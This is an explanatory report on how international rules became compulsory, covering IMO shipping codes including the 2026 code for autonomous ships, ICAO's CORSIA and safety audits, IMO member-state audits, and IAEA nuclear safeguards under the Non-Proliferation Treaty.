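The Polar Code covers ships in Arctic and Antarctic waters. IMO issued guidelines for the Arctic in 2002 and for both regions in 2009. The binding code took effect on 1 January 2017, through amendments to SOLAS for safety and to MARPOL for pollution. Each of its two halves still includes guidance alongside the mandatory rules.

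| Code | First issued as advice | Compulsory from | Approximate years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous goods** | 1965 | January 2004 | 38 |
| **Safety management** | 1989 as guidelines, 1993 as a code | July 1998 for the first group of ships, July 2002 for the rest | 9 and 13 from the guidelines; 5 and 9 from the code |
| **Polar waters** | 2002 for the Arctic, 2009 for both regions | January 2017 | 14 from the first guidelines; 7 from the second |
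| **Autonomous ships** | July 2026 | January 2032, if IMO keeps to its plan | 5½ |

Three finished cases and one plan are too few to establish a trend, although the intervals appear to be shrinking. The table also leaves out codes that never became compulsory, so it cannot show how often recommended codes become binding. For example, IMO first issued its code for mobile offshore drilling units in 1979, and it is still a recommendation. The Maritime Safety Committee amended it again in May 2026.

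### "Generally accepted" standards in the law of the sea

A different treaty may also require a state to follow IMO's rules. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994, sets out the general rights and duties of states at sea and leaves the technical detail to others. Article 94 requires flag states to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices" when they regulate the safety of their ships. Article 211 requires their laws on pollution from ships to have at least the same effect as generally accepted rules set through "the competent international organization", which in practice means IMO.

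Generally accepted international standards are the minimum that flag states must require of their own ships and the maximum that coastal states may require of foreign ships passing through their territorial sea. Under Article 21 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may not apply its own rules on design, construction, crewing or equipment to those foreign ships unless the rules give effect to such standards.

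The convention does not define "generally accepted", and lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers a standard that a particular state has never accepted. On a narrow reading it does not, because states are bound only by what they consent to. But this reading makes the clause almost redundant, since a state that has ratified SOLAS, for example, must already follow it.

On a broader reading, a state consented to the reference itself when it joined the convention, so it must follow any standard that enough other states have accepted. In 2000 a committee of the International Law Association, a body of academic and practising lawyers, took a position close to this view. It gave more weight to whether states follow a standard in practice than to the legal status of the document that contains it. But nobody has agreed how many states, or how much tonnage, would be enough. The broader reading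 can also be stricter than SOLAS, which lets its parties object to an amendment.

In 2016 the tribunal in the South China Sea case between the Philippines and China held that Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea incorporates the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, and that they therefore bound China. Both countries had also joined those regulations directly, so the ruling did not settle whether Article 94 makes them binding on a state that has not joined them.

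The dispute has little practical effect for the ISM Code, because the parties to SOLAS register nearly all of the world's merchant tonnage. It matters more for treaties with fewer parties, and could matter for recommended codes. If states' practice matters more than a code's legal status, a code that most flag states follow might become binding without a treaty clause. Governments that vote for a code because it is voluntary have good reason to resist that conclusion.

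### Autonomous ships: a voluntary phase with a planned end

In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which covers ships controlled by computers or people ashore. The code has applied since 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. When IMO announced the voluntary code, it also said it planned to make it mandatory under SOLAS (IMO, 2026).

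The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). A ship does not have to be empty of people to fall under it. DNV, a company that certifies ships, explains that the code applies to individual autonomous or remote functions even when a crew on board performs the others. These ships must still comply with SOLAS, and the code adds requirements where SOLAS does not deal adequately with the new technology:

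- **Approval.** A risk assessment is part of the process. IMO also lists system design, cybersecurity, connectivity, fire safety, navigation, and search and rescue among the subjects covered.
- **The master.** A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times. The master may be ashore but must be able to intervene.
- **The control centre.** A remote operations centre needs certification from the flag state of each ship it operates.

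The code is "goal-based", meaning it sets goals, functions and expected performance but lets the builder choose the equipment. That suits a technology that is still changing, but it shifts much of the difficulty to whoever approves the ship. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at a professional institute for marine engineers, gives an example in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*. Each system has an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. If the weather pushes a ship outside that range, the ship must fall back to a safe state. Someone has to decide where the boundary lies, how the ship detects that it is close, and what evidence would prove the fallback safe. Talbot thinks a goal-based code is right to leave such questions to engineers and regulators, but he warns that the sector could fragment if every supplier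 and regulator answers them separately.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) finds a tension in an advanced draft of the code, which defines an autonomous ship by its ability to operate without human intervention yet requires human oversight and control. She also sees gaps in how the code fits with the law of the sea. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through territorial waters, but a ship whose sensors collect information about the coast, even unintentionally, might lose it. The draft resolution urged coastal states to admit autonomous ships if satisfied that they fully comply with the code, but while the code is voluntary, they are not obliged to.

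IMO plans to use the years before the binding version as an "experience-building phase". Flag states and companies will apply the voluntary code and submit data. According to the Coast Guard, analysts will then look for places where the evidence supports changing or adding to the text. IMO's timetable runs as follows:

1. **December 2026.** The Maritime Safety Committee re-establishes a working group to develop a framework for the phase.
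2. **2028.** Work starts on the mandatory code, drawing on the voluntary one and on the results of the phase. The committee considers a new SOLAS chapter to give it force.
3. **By 1 July 2030.** IMO adopts the mandatory code.
4. **1 January 2032.** The mandatory code enters into force.

The last two dates are eighteen months apart, the shortest period that tacit acceptance allows under SOLAS. The Coast Guard expected the committee to finalise the framework at its December 2026 session, though IMO had promised less in its timetable. IMO had announced no decision by 5 December.

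On this timetable, drafting will begin after little more than a year of organised data collection. IMO describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, so the data may come mostly from trials and from ships with only a few automated functions. DNV reports that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete, so the code may not reflect all the evidence from that phase. DNV also reports that the committee recognised it may need to revisit the 2032 date, which is the earliest possible. The roadmap does not oblige any member state to vote for the code.

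Not every new IMO code has a date for becoming mandatory. In May 2026 the same committee approved a road map for a non-mandatory Maritime Cyber Code, and another IMO committee will lead the work.

### CORSIA: compulsory from 2027, on paper

ICAO has tried a planned voluntary phase on a larger scale and on a more divisive subject. In 2016 its Assembly agreed to set up the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines in the scheme offset part of their emissions by paying for climate projects elsewhere. Like the Net-Zero Framework, CORSIA puts a cost on carbon, but the money buys credits instead of going into a fund run by the UN agency.

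The scheme covers a route only if the states at both ends take part. Each year ICAO calculates how far total emissions on covered routes exceed a baseline of 85 percent of the 2019 level. It expresses the excess as a share of that year's emissions, and every airline must at present offset the same share of its own. *Presidential pardon gives no cost airlines the all clear* (2026), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, puts the bill for US airlines' 2024 emissions at $126.9 million, assuming $15 a tonne, which implies about 8.5 million tonnes of credits. Carbon Pulse's *US airlines set for huge share of 2024 CORSIA carbon offset demand* (2026) gives the airlines' covered emissions as just over 55 million tonnes, so they would offset roughly 15 percent.

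States chose whether to join the pilot phase of 2021 to 2023 and the first phase of 2024 to 2026. In the second phase, from 2027 to 2035, traffic data decide, according to ICAO's *CORSIA State Pairs*. The measure is the revenue tonne-kilometre, one tonne of paying load carried for one kilometre, and the reference year is 2018. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) gives two tests, and a state is included if it meets either:

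- Its airlines had more than 0.5 percent of the world's international traffic.
- It belongs to the group of largest states that together account for 90 percent of that traffic. ICAO ranks states from the largest down and adds up their shares until it reaches 90 percent.

Least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt, but they may volunteer, as may any state below the thresholds. ICAO counts 134 participating states from 2027, up from 88 in 2021. The share of emissions covered depends heavily on which states take part. IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimates in *Growing commitment to CORSIA* that routes between participants accounted for about 60 percent of international aviation emissions from 2021 to 2023 and will account for at least 85 percent from 2027. IATA named Brazil, China, India, Russia and Vietnam as states with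 heavy air traffic that were still outside the scheme in 2025.

CORSIA, ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme, is less binding than the ISM Code. Its detailed rules are Standards in an annex to the Chicago Convention, so a state can notify ICAO that its own rules differ. ICAO also cannot bill airlines directly. According to Climate Focus (2026), national law has to require airlines to cancel eligible credits equal to their obligation in a designated public registry and to give the state a verified report. Without such a law, airlines have no legal duty to comply. Because each state supervises its own airlines, a European carrier could have to pay for offsets on a route that an American competitor flies without paying for any.

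In April 2026 a group of companies and campaigners wrote in a *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026) that Russia, China, Brazil, India and the United States had not put CORSIA into national law. The signatories want the EU to charge for more flights, so they have an interest in presenting CORSIA as weak. Even so, the gap is a serious one if their list is correct, because it includes several of the largest aviation markets. Their governments' positions differ:

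- **United States.** It takes part in the voluntary phase. Carbon Market Watch reports that it has made no commitment beyond that, and that it will not act until large markets such as China and India join.
- **China.** In 2022 it entered a written reservation to the entire CORSIA resolution, according to GreenAir News. No state filed one during the 2025 Assembly session, as ICAO (2025) notes. But David Ma, in a commentary published as that session opened, wrote that China should not be expected to treat 2027 as a binding deadline, and that it wanted credit for its domestic measures instead. This was not an official statement.
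- **India.** The government has decided to take part from 2027, according to Aviation News Online's *India to participate in CORSIA from 2027*.
- **Vietnam.** It joined a year early, in January 2026, as LatestLY's *Vietnam to join international carbon offsetting scheme for aviation* reported.

The American administration that threatened sanctions over shipping's Net-Zero Framework has stayed in CORSIA. Transport & Environment's *The climate deal Trump won't kill*, also from a campaign group, says it did so because the scheme "asks almost nothing of the United States" and serves to keep stricter European measures away. Carbon Market Watch's figures support the first claim. At the EU's carbon price of about $80 a tonne, and with all covered emissions included, the airlines' bill for 2024 would have been $4.39 billion. A long voluntary phase may have made CORSIA easier to accept, but so did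 its low price, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Saudi Arabia also opposed the shipping charge but defends CORSIA. According to the German article *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026), Saudi Arabia and Qatar want CORSIA to remain the only climate instrument for international flights.

Their target is the EU's emissions trading system, under which airlines pay for carbon on flights within Europe. The EU has so far exempted flights to the rest of the world and accepted CORSIA for them, but EU law made that exemption conditional. The European Commission had to assess by July 2026 whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA enough, and if it found that ICAO had not, it would have to propose covering more flights, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. GreenAir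 News reports that one test was whether participating countries represented more than 70 percent of international aviation emissions.

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed to charge for departing flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres, a limit that SWP (2026), a German research institute, describes. ICAO objected that airlines could pay twice for the same emissions and that the plan would undermine the only global scheme. Some EU governments also prefer the present division, which they called "a carefully calibrated balance" in a statement that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated.

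The EU's extension would start in 2029. Under CORSIA, airlines have until January 2028 to cancel credits for the last three voluntary years, and until January 2031 for the first three compulsory ones.

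## How voluntary audits of governments became compulsory

A binding rule has little effect in a country where nobody applies it. A government may accept every Standard on pilots' licences and still employ no one qualified to test a pilot. ICAO and IMO use audits to find such gaps, and these audits were voluntary at first and later became compulsory. This change fits the common account of voluntary measures turning into mandates better than most of the technical rules do, although demands for something stronger came early in both cases.

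### What the auditors examine

ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation authority, not its airlines, airports or aircraft. They look for eight "critical elements" of a supervisory system, which ICAO divides into two groups. Five are things a state has to set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with money and staff, qualified technical personnel, and guidance and tools for them. For the other three, the state has to license people and companies before they operate, keep inspecting them afterwards, and make them correct the faults that inspectors find.

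Other countries have a direct interest in the answer. ICAO's *Transition to a comprehensive systems approach for audits* (2004) points out that pilots trained in one state fly all over the world, and that airlines and aircraft certified by one state operate in many others. Passengers and people on the ground abroad therefore depend on a regulator that their own government does not control.

### Aviation: from 67 assessments to every member state

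In 1992 ICAO's Assembly noted in a resolution that some states might have difficulty supervising their airlines, and called on other states to provide money and technical help, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. In 1995 some states complained that ICAO had no means of ensuring that every member met its duties.

ICAO responded with voluntary assessments, which began in 1996. Donations from member states paid for them, and they covered only the Chicago Convention's annexes on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* describes the aim as finding out whether there was a problem at all. Within two years, assessors had completed 67 assessments and confirmed that weak supervision was a worldwide problem.

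In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal to discuss the results. They made 38 recommendations, including a compulsory audit programme. They reasoned that if ICAO paid for the audits from its regular budget and audited every state, all states would face the same criteria and method.

The Assembly agreed by consensus in October 1998. Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that the first three years would cost $5 million, or about $27,000 for each of the 185 member states. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) replaced the voluntary assessments on 1 January 1999.

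ICAO made audits compulsory through a standard memorandum of understanding, which its Council approved. Every state had to sign it unchanged, so no government could negotiate a narrower audit for itself. This was quicker than amending the Chicago Convention, but it gave the duty to accept audits a less secure legal basis. A resolution the Council drafted for the 2004 Assembly only "urges" states to accept audits on ICAO's schedule "as much as practicable".

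Governments probably found the programme easier to accept because ICAO presented it as a way to get help. Assad Kotaite, then president of the Council, told Warwick that states had the will to follow the standards. But the voluntary audits had shown that states were poorly informed, short of money or without the necessary laws. "I do not like sanctions," Kotaite said, arguing that a boycott would not make a country's airspace safe.

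From 2005 the audits covered the safety provisions of all safety-related annexes. ICAO had planned to add a few annexes at a time, beginning with air traffic services and aerodromes, but it found that the rules in those two depended on provisions in many others, so auditing them separately would be slow and expensive.

### Who may read the results

ICAO widened access to the results in steps:

- **Voluntary assessments.** Only the assessed state received the results.
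- **From 1999.** The audited state received the full report, and all other member states could read a summary on a secure website.
- **From the expansion in 2005.** All member states could read the full report.
- **2006.** The heads of aviation authorities agreed that ICAO should post audit results on its public website.
- **2007 and 2010.** States first asked ICAO to tell all members at once about the most serious unresolved problems. Three years later the Assembly told the Council to find a way of making those problems public too.

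Confidentiality may have encouraged states to volunteer for the early assessments, but it kept the findings from an airline's passengers and from the governments of the countries it flew to. Anyone can now compare countries' scores by technical area in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. ICAO believes that this openness makes states fix problems faster. Warwick described ICAO's power to publish as "effectively giving it an enforcement mechanism", and it remains the main pressure ICAO itself can apply.

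### How ICAO calculates a score

Auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each one satisfactory, unsatisfactory or not applicable. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, can skip questions about supervising aircraft design. The result is a percentage that ICAO calls "effective implementation":

**Effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

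In 2023, for example, auditors marked 53 questions about Nigeria's aerodromes unsatisfactory. The scores in African Pilot (2026) imply that 124 questions applied, so 71, or 57.3 percent, were satisfactory. After a follow-up mission in April 2026, Nigeria's preliminary score was 95.2 percent, or 118 out of 124. It had therefore corrected 47 of the 53 faults in about three years.

Every question counts equally, so a state raises its score as much by writing a missing procedure as by carrying out inspections it had neglected. ICAO therefore also calculates one score for the three elements that measure practice, and another for a set of priority questions on matters with a large effect on operational safety.

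The difference between paper and practice shows in the global averages. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* compares 159 states over ten years:

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation law** | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| **Detailed regulations** | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| **Authority and its functions** | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
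| **Qualified technical staff** | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| **Guidance and tools** | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| **Licensing and certification** | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| **Continuing inspection** | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| **Resolving safety issues** | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

States have improved more at setting up a regulator than at using it. Scores for the first five elements rose by 9.6 points on average, and scores for the last three rose by 3.7. Resolving safety issues, the element that includes penalties for companies, had both the lowest score and the smallest gain. For example, almost 60 percent of states had no working process for acting against an aerodrome operator that failed to correct a fault within a reasonable time.

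### Significant safety concerns and continuous monitoring

ICAO has a separate category for immediate danger, the "significant safety concern", so a low score does not by itself mean that flying is immediately dangerous. The category applies when a state lets a company or person keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. For instance, an airline might hold a valid certificate that its government should not have issued.

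ICAO warns that even this finding does not show that a particular airline is unsafe, because it concerns the government's supervision. In a paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) counted nine unresolved concerns at the end of 2024, in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One dated from 2018.

Until 2010 ICAO audited states in fixed rounds. Since January 2013 it has used what it calls continuous monitoring. States upload information to an online platform, and ICAO decides where to send auditors based on earlier results, air traffic volume and progress in correcting faults. It can check some corrections from documents alone and send a smaller team to verify others. It can also issue a "mandatory information request", which a state must answer under the agreement it signed.

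By the end of 2024, 26 years into its compulsory audit programme, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states. Those 187 states supervise 99 percent of international air traffic. The six it had not audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen, several of which have been at war.

The global average score has risen slowly, from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024 according to the ten-year comparison, though the Assembly paper gives 67.7 percent for 2024. Aviación al Día reports 69.8 percent for 2025, and African Pilot gives 70.4 percent in spring 2026. At the end of 2024, 133 states scored at least 60 percent, and an ICAO (2025) poster lists 86 with at least 75 percent.

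States do not always improve between audits. Among states with more than one audit under continuous monitoring, 50 raised their scores, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 saw their scores fall, by an average of 15.3. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, 25 states gained an average of 11.2 points and 17 lost an average of 17.0, for a net change of about minus 0.2 points per audit.

### Shipping takes the treaty route

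IMO's audit scheme grew out of a 1999 invitation from the UN Commission on Sustainable Development to develop binding measures to ensure that ships of all flags met international rules. In 2002 a group of member states proposed stronger guidelines for flag states, but others wanted to cover what governments do as port and coastal states as well. According to IMO, its Assembly approved the development of a voluntary audit scheme in November 2003. Two years later the Assembly adopted a code as the audit standard.

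IMO's voluntary audits ran from September 2006 to December 2015 and covered 67 member states, as many as ICAO had assessed in its first two years. In July 2009, less than three years after the first audit, IMO's Council decided to make the scheme permanent and general. Legal work took up most of the remaining six and a half years.

Making audits compulsory took more work at IMO than at ICAO because IMO put the duty into treaties. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* lists nine sets of amendments, covering SOLAS, the pollution rules in MARPOL, seafarers' training, load lines, tonnage measurement and the prevention of collisions. Under these amendments, a state party to the treaties must facilitate an audit and carry out a programme of corrections. The audit standard is the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, a revision of the 2005 code. IMO incorporated this code by reference, as it had the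 safety management code, but this time the duties fell on governments rather than shipping companies.

Most of the amendments took effect on 1 January 2016, and compulsory audits began the following month. IMO planned to finish the first round by December 2025 but finished it in June 2026, having audited 168 states, which it says is 94 percent of its members. Progress was slowest during the Covid-19 pandemic. The audits that IMO has summarised include only one from 2020 and two from 2021.

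*IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments, 12th Session (III 12)* (2026), by the ship managers' association InterManager, describes how governments interpreted the audit results in July 2026. An analysis of 112 audits from 2016 to 2024 grouped the recurrent shortcomings into five areas and their causes into four, and concluded that states were failing to put specific treaty provisions into effect. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* reports the same conclusion from the first 82 audits, so the later audits did not change the overall finding.

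The sub-committee took up two more concrete problems. States had difficulty with the rules on seafarers' fitness for duty, which include minimum hours of rest. Many treaty provisions also require equipment or arrangements to be "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the flag state's maritime authority. If an authority has never decided what it will accept, it has no standard to apply. The sub-committee set up a group to list all such provisions and write guidance on them.

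| | ICAO | IMO |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary audits** | 1996 to 1998 | 2006 to 2015 |
| **States audited voluntarily** | About 70 | 67 |
| **Compulsory from** | January 1999 | January 2016 |
| **Source of the duty** | Assembly resolution and a standard agreement with each state | Amendments to treaties |
| **States audited under the compulsory scheme** | 187 | 168 |
| **What the public can see** | A score for each audited state | Anonymous summaries, and reports that the audited state agrees to release |
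| **Continuous monitoring** | Since 2013 | From July 2027, when the second round starts |

The IMO's audits rest on a firmer legal duty than ICAO's, but the IMO publishes less about them. One designated official from each IMO member can read other states' summary reports and plans for correction, but the audited state controls what reaches the public. A shipowner choosing a flag, or a cargo owner choosing a ship, cannot look up a government's result as an air passenger can. Governments may accept compulsory audits without accepting public results, or the reverse.

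### What the volunteers supplied

The voluntary assessments gave ICAO evidence of weak supervision that it could not easily have obtained otherwise. Until then, the weakness had only been suspected. The heads of aviation authorities had results from dozens of countries when they recommended compulsory audits. IMO's Council likewise considered the progress of its voluntary audits before deciding to extend them to all members.

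The voluntary phase also let both organisations test their methods. From December 2013, IMO deliberately ran the remaining voluntary audits under the procedures and code that would become compulsory two years later. Auditors gained practice too, which mattered because neither organisation employs enough of its own and both depend on experts lent by governments.

Assessing only volunteers could not show what was happening in the states that stayed away. By October 1998, 85 of ICAO's 185 members had asked for an assessment and 100 had not. Some of those 100 may have had strong regulators and seen no need for one, while others may have had weak regulators and wanted nobody to find out. ICAO could not tell which were which from the volunteers' average results, and donations could not guarantee enough money to visit every state. This gap in coverage was an argument for making audits compulsory,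 and more experience with voluntary assessments would not have closed it.

The length of the trial seems to have mattered little. ICAO went from its first voluntary assessment to a compulsory programme in about three years, while IMO took more than nine. The main difference was the legal route each chose after deciding to make audits compulsory. In nuclear safety, by contrast, governments have used voluntary reviews for decades and refused to make them compulsory.

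### Notice, old results and no penalties

Both schemes give governments notice of an audit. ICAO publishes its provisional plan each June for the following year, so a government has at least six months to prepare. It can use that time to hire inspectors, which is useful, but it can also prepare only for the audit questions. ICAO has found that regulators of air navigation often write technical guidance that mirrors the protocol questions instead of explaining what an inspector should check.

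States can also postpone audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that states postponed ten ICAO safety activities between 2022 and 2024, and seven in 2025 alone, when ICAO completed only 20. States asked to postpone about 30 percent of aviation security audits, which are a separate programme. If a state keeps delaying, ICAO's current manual allows ICAO to issue a mandatory information request and then, if appropriate, a significant safety concern, which can lead to a published warning.

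Audits have become less frequent, and postponements make this problem worse. ICAO carried out about 40 a year in the round that ended in 2010, but only 36 full audits in the three years from 2022 to 2024. At that rate it would need 16 years to audit all its members once. Follow-up missions and document checks update some scores in between, but others may be many years old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of ICAO's monitoring work in 2026, sees a clear need to explore time limits for old results, though ICAO has not decided on any.

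The shortage of auditors limits how quickly this can change. ICAO listed 114 qualified auditors and experts at the end of 2024, most of them on loan for short periods. IMO is also asking governments to nominate more auditors.

The scope of an audit can also be contentious. In July 2026 marine insurers and others asked IMO to consider clarifying how its auditors assess the training and supervision of port inspectors. The sub-committee agreed that these inspectors needed more support, but decided not to change the audit framework or its guidance for now.

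Compulsory audits gave neither organisation any new power to punish. The audited state writes its own plan of corrections, and the auditors can return to check it. In 2025 ICAO recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985. Other governments, chiefly the United States and the European Union, impose harsher consequences by restricting airlines from countries whose supervision they consider inadequate.

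## How nuclear safeguards went from a seller's condition to a treaty duty

A government can restrict foreign airlines because they want to land at its airports. In the 1950s, suppliers of reactors and nuclear fuel had similar leverage over their customers, and they demanded inspections as a condition of sale. By 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made inspections a duty, but only for states without nuclear weapons.

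### Inspection as a term of sale

American planners at first thought inspection was too weak. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in March 1946 consultants to the US government warned against relying on inspectors amid "an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy by national governments". The United States proposed instead that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union preferred national ownership with periodic international inspections. Western governments objected that such inspections would miss secret weapons programmes, according to *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018).

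States later adopted something close to the Soviet proposal. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) argues that the states knew its weaknesses but thought imperfect control was better than none.

The change began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The United States began exporting it under bilateral agreements in which it reserved the right to control how buyers used the technology. Some exporters sent their own inspectors, who measured material at the buyer's plant and took samples home for analysis.

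Buyers saw inspection as a drawback. In 1957 France would accept Canadian controls on uranium only if Canada charged less than the going price for uranium without controls. Canada refused to sell on those terms.

The physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American delegation at technical talks in Geneva in 1955, saw nothing political in inspecting what the future IAEA would supply. "We are simply speaking of a contract which has been made," he said. A country that asked for a kilogram of enriched material would accept supervision of that kilogram. On this view, a state that bought nothing had no duty to accept inspection. The IAEA's Statute followed the same logic. Soviet and Indian negotiators made sure that a state could join the agency without accepting safeguards.

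### Handing the inspections to the IAEA

The agency had little to inspect at first. Its founders had expected it to supply much of the world's nuclear material, but governments continued to supply most of it directly to one another. *IAEA safeguards*, a history by Grumm, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes a staff in 1959 of five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and no facilities to safeguard.

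In January 1961, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the first general safeguards rules, known as INFCIRC/26 (Information Circular 26). They covered reactors with a thermal output of less than 100 megawatts and the material those reactors used or produced. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway.

The rules gave supplier governments a common standard, which Washington needed before it could hand its own inspection rights to the agency. Western suppliers had spent years trying to agree on a joint position but disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be. A supplier that was alone in insisting on strict terms risked losing the sale.

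Between 1961 and 1963, Kennedy administration officials debated whether to persuade existing customers to move from American to IAEA inspection or to use more coercive means. Many customers had misgivings about IAEA safeguards, and the officials settled on persuasion as the general rule. The United States also set an example by voluntarily placing four of its own reactors under the agency's safeguards in 1962. It then slowly transferred its inspection rights to the agency, one agreement at a time, and most other exporters followed.

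A fuller set of rules, INFCIRC/66, replaced the first in 1965 and removed the limit on reactor size. Revisions in 1966 and 1968 added reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, and plants that make new fuel. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that agreements under these rules are "item-specific", meaning they apply to listed facilities, equipment and material, and to whatever a state produces with them. If a buyer puts its own uranium into a safeguarded reactor, the plutonium formed there comes under safeguards too. A reactor that the state designed, built and fuelled without help stays outside safeguards unless the state volunteers it.

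That limit became more important during the 1960s. Grumm writes that industrial states without nuclear weapons were developing nuclear activities that no longer depended entirely on foreign supplies, so sellers were losing leverage over them. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and the Soviet Union feared that West Germany might build one. The Soviet government had earlier sided with critics of safeguards but became one of their strongest supporters, as the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev later acknowledged.

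Carlson and colleagues say that the inspections of the 1960s also helped, by reassuring governments that had doubted whether the system could work. But that success alone would not have persuaded industrial states to open every plant they had built for themselves to inspection. The two superpowers wanted all those plants inspected for security reasons, and they needed a treaty to achieve this.

### What Article III requires

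In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty that left Article III, on inspection, blank. Governments completed the article within a year. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them. Article III requires it to accept IAEA safeguards to verify that promise. The safeguards must apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control anywhere. In practice, that material is uranium, plutonium and thorium, whoever supplied it. Mexico had already accepted such coverage voluntarily, under a 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America.

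Article III also required sellers to make safeguards a condition of sale, which had previously been their choice. A party may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material. A supplier could no longer lawfully win a contract by offering to waive inspections.

Under the treaty, inspectors gained a right of entry only after a state concluded an agreement with the IAEA, and nobody had settled what such an agreement should contain. A committee open to all the agency's members met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971 to work this out. Nearly 50 states took part, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which had little or no intention of joining the treaty. The committee produced INFCIRC/153, the model for what are now called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

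The terms of INFCIRC/153 bind a state only after it has put them into its own agreement with the IAEA. In shipping, by contrast, a single amendment to SOLAS made the safety management code binding on nearly all the treaty's parties at once.

The committee's hardest question was how the IAEA would know what material a country had. Myron Kratzer, an American official, wanted the agency to have as much information as possible. South Africa proposed that it should deal only with material the state had reported. Hungary's delegate replied that this would let a state "decide unilaterally" what to declare, and most delegations agreed with him.

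The compromise makes the state's own declaration the starting point, but allows the IAEA to question it. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and routine inspections take place at agreed "strategic points". If the results do not satisfy the agency, it can request a "special inspection", including at places the state has not declared, but it must consult the state first. Roehrlich notes that the agency has almost never used this power.

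The model agreement also has a more modest aim than the treaty, under which safeguards are meant to prevent diversion. INFCIRC/153 aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. The board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even if inspectors have not proved that missing material went into a bomb.

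The new duty was looser than the old contracts in one respect. Item-specific agreements banned any military use of the supplied items, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans only nuclear explosives. A state can therefore ask to suspend safeguards on material for other military uses, such as fuelling a submarine reactor, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and no supplier's peaceful-use condition covers the material. No state had used this provision by 2020, according to Carlson and colleagues.

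### The bargain, and who stays outside it

States without nuclear weapons received three main things in return for accepting inspection. They gained some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised wide exchange of technology. All parties also agreed, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

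The treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Article III does not require them to accept safeguards, but each has signed a voluntary-offer agreement that lets it choose which civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. It can also add or remove material, or withdraw a facility. The agency inspects only some of what they offer, and usually cuts these inspections first when money is short.

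| | Item-specific agreement | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Voluntary-offer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | India, Israel and Pakistan | Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| **What it covers** | Listed items, and material produced with them | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Facilities the state offers |
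| **Why the state accepted it** | Usually a condition of supply | Article III | Its own choice |
| **Can the state withdraw facilities at will?** | No | No | Yes |

One defence of the exemption is that safeguards verify a promise not to make nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear-weapon states have not made. Confirming that a French power station's fuel had stayed in civilian use would not show whether France was making bombs, because France has other material for them. The inspections would also take money and staff away from countries where diverting material to weapons would break the treaty.

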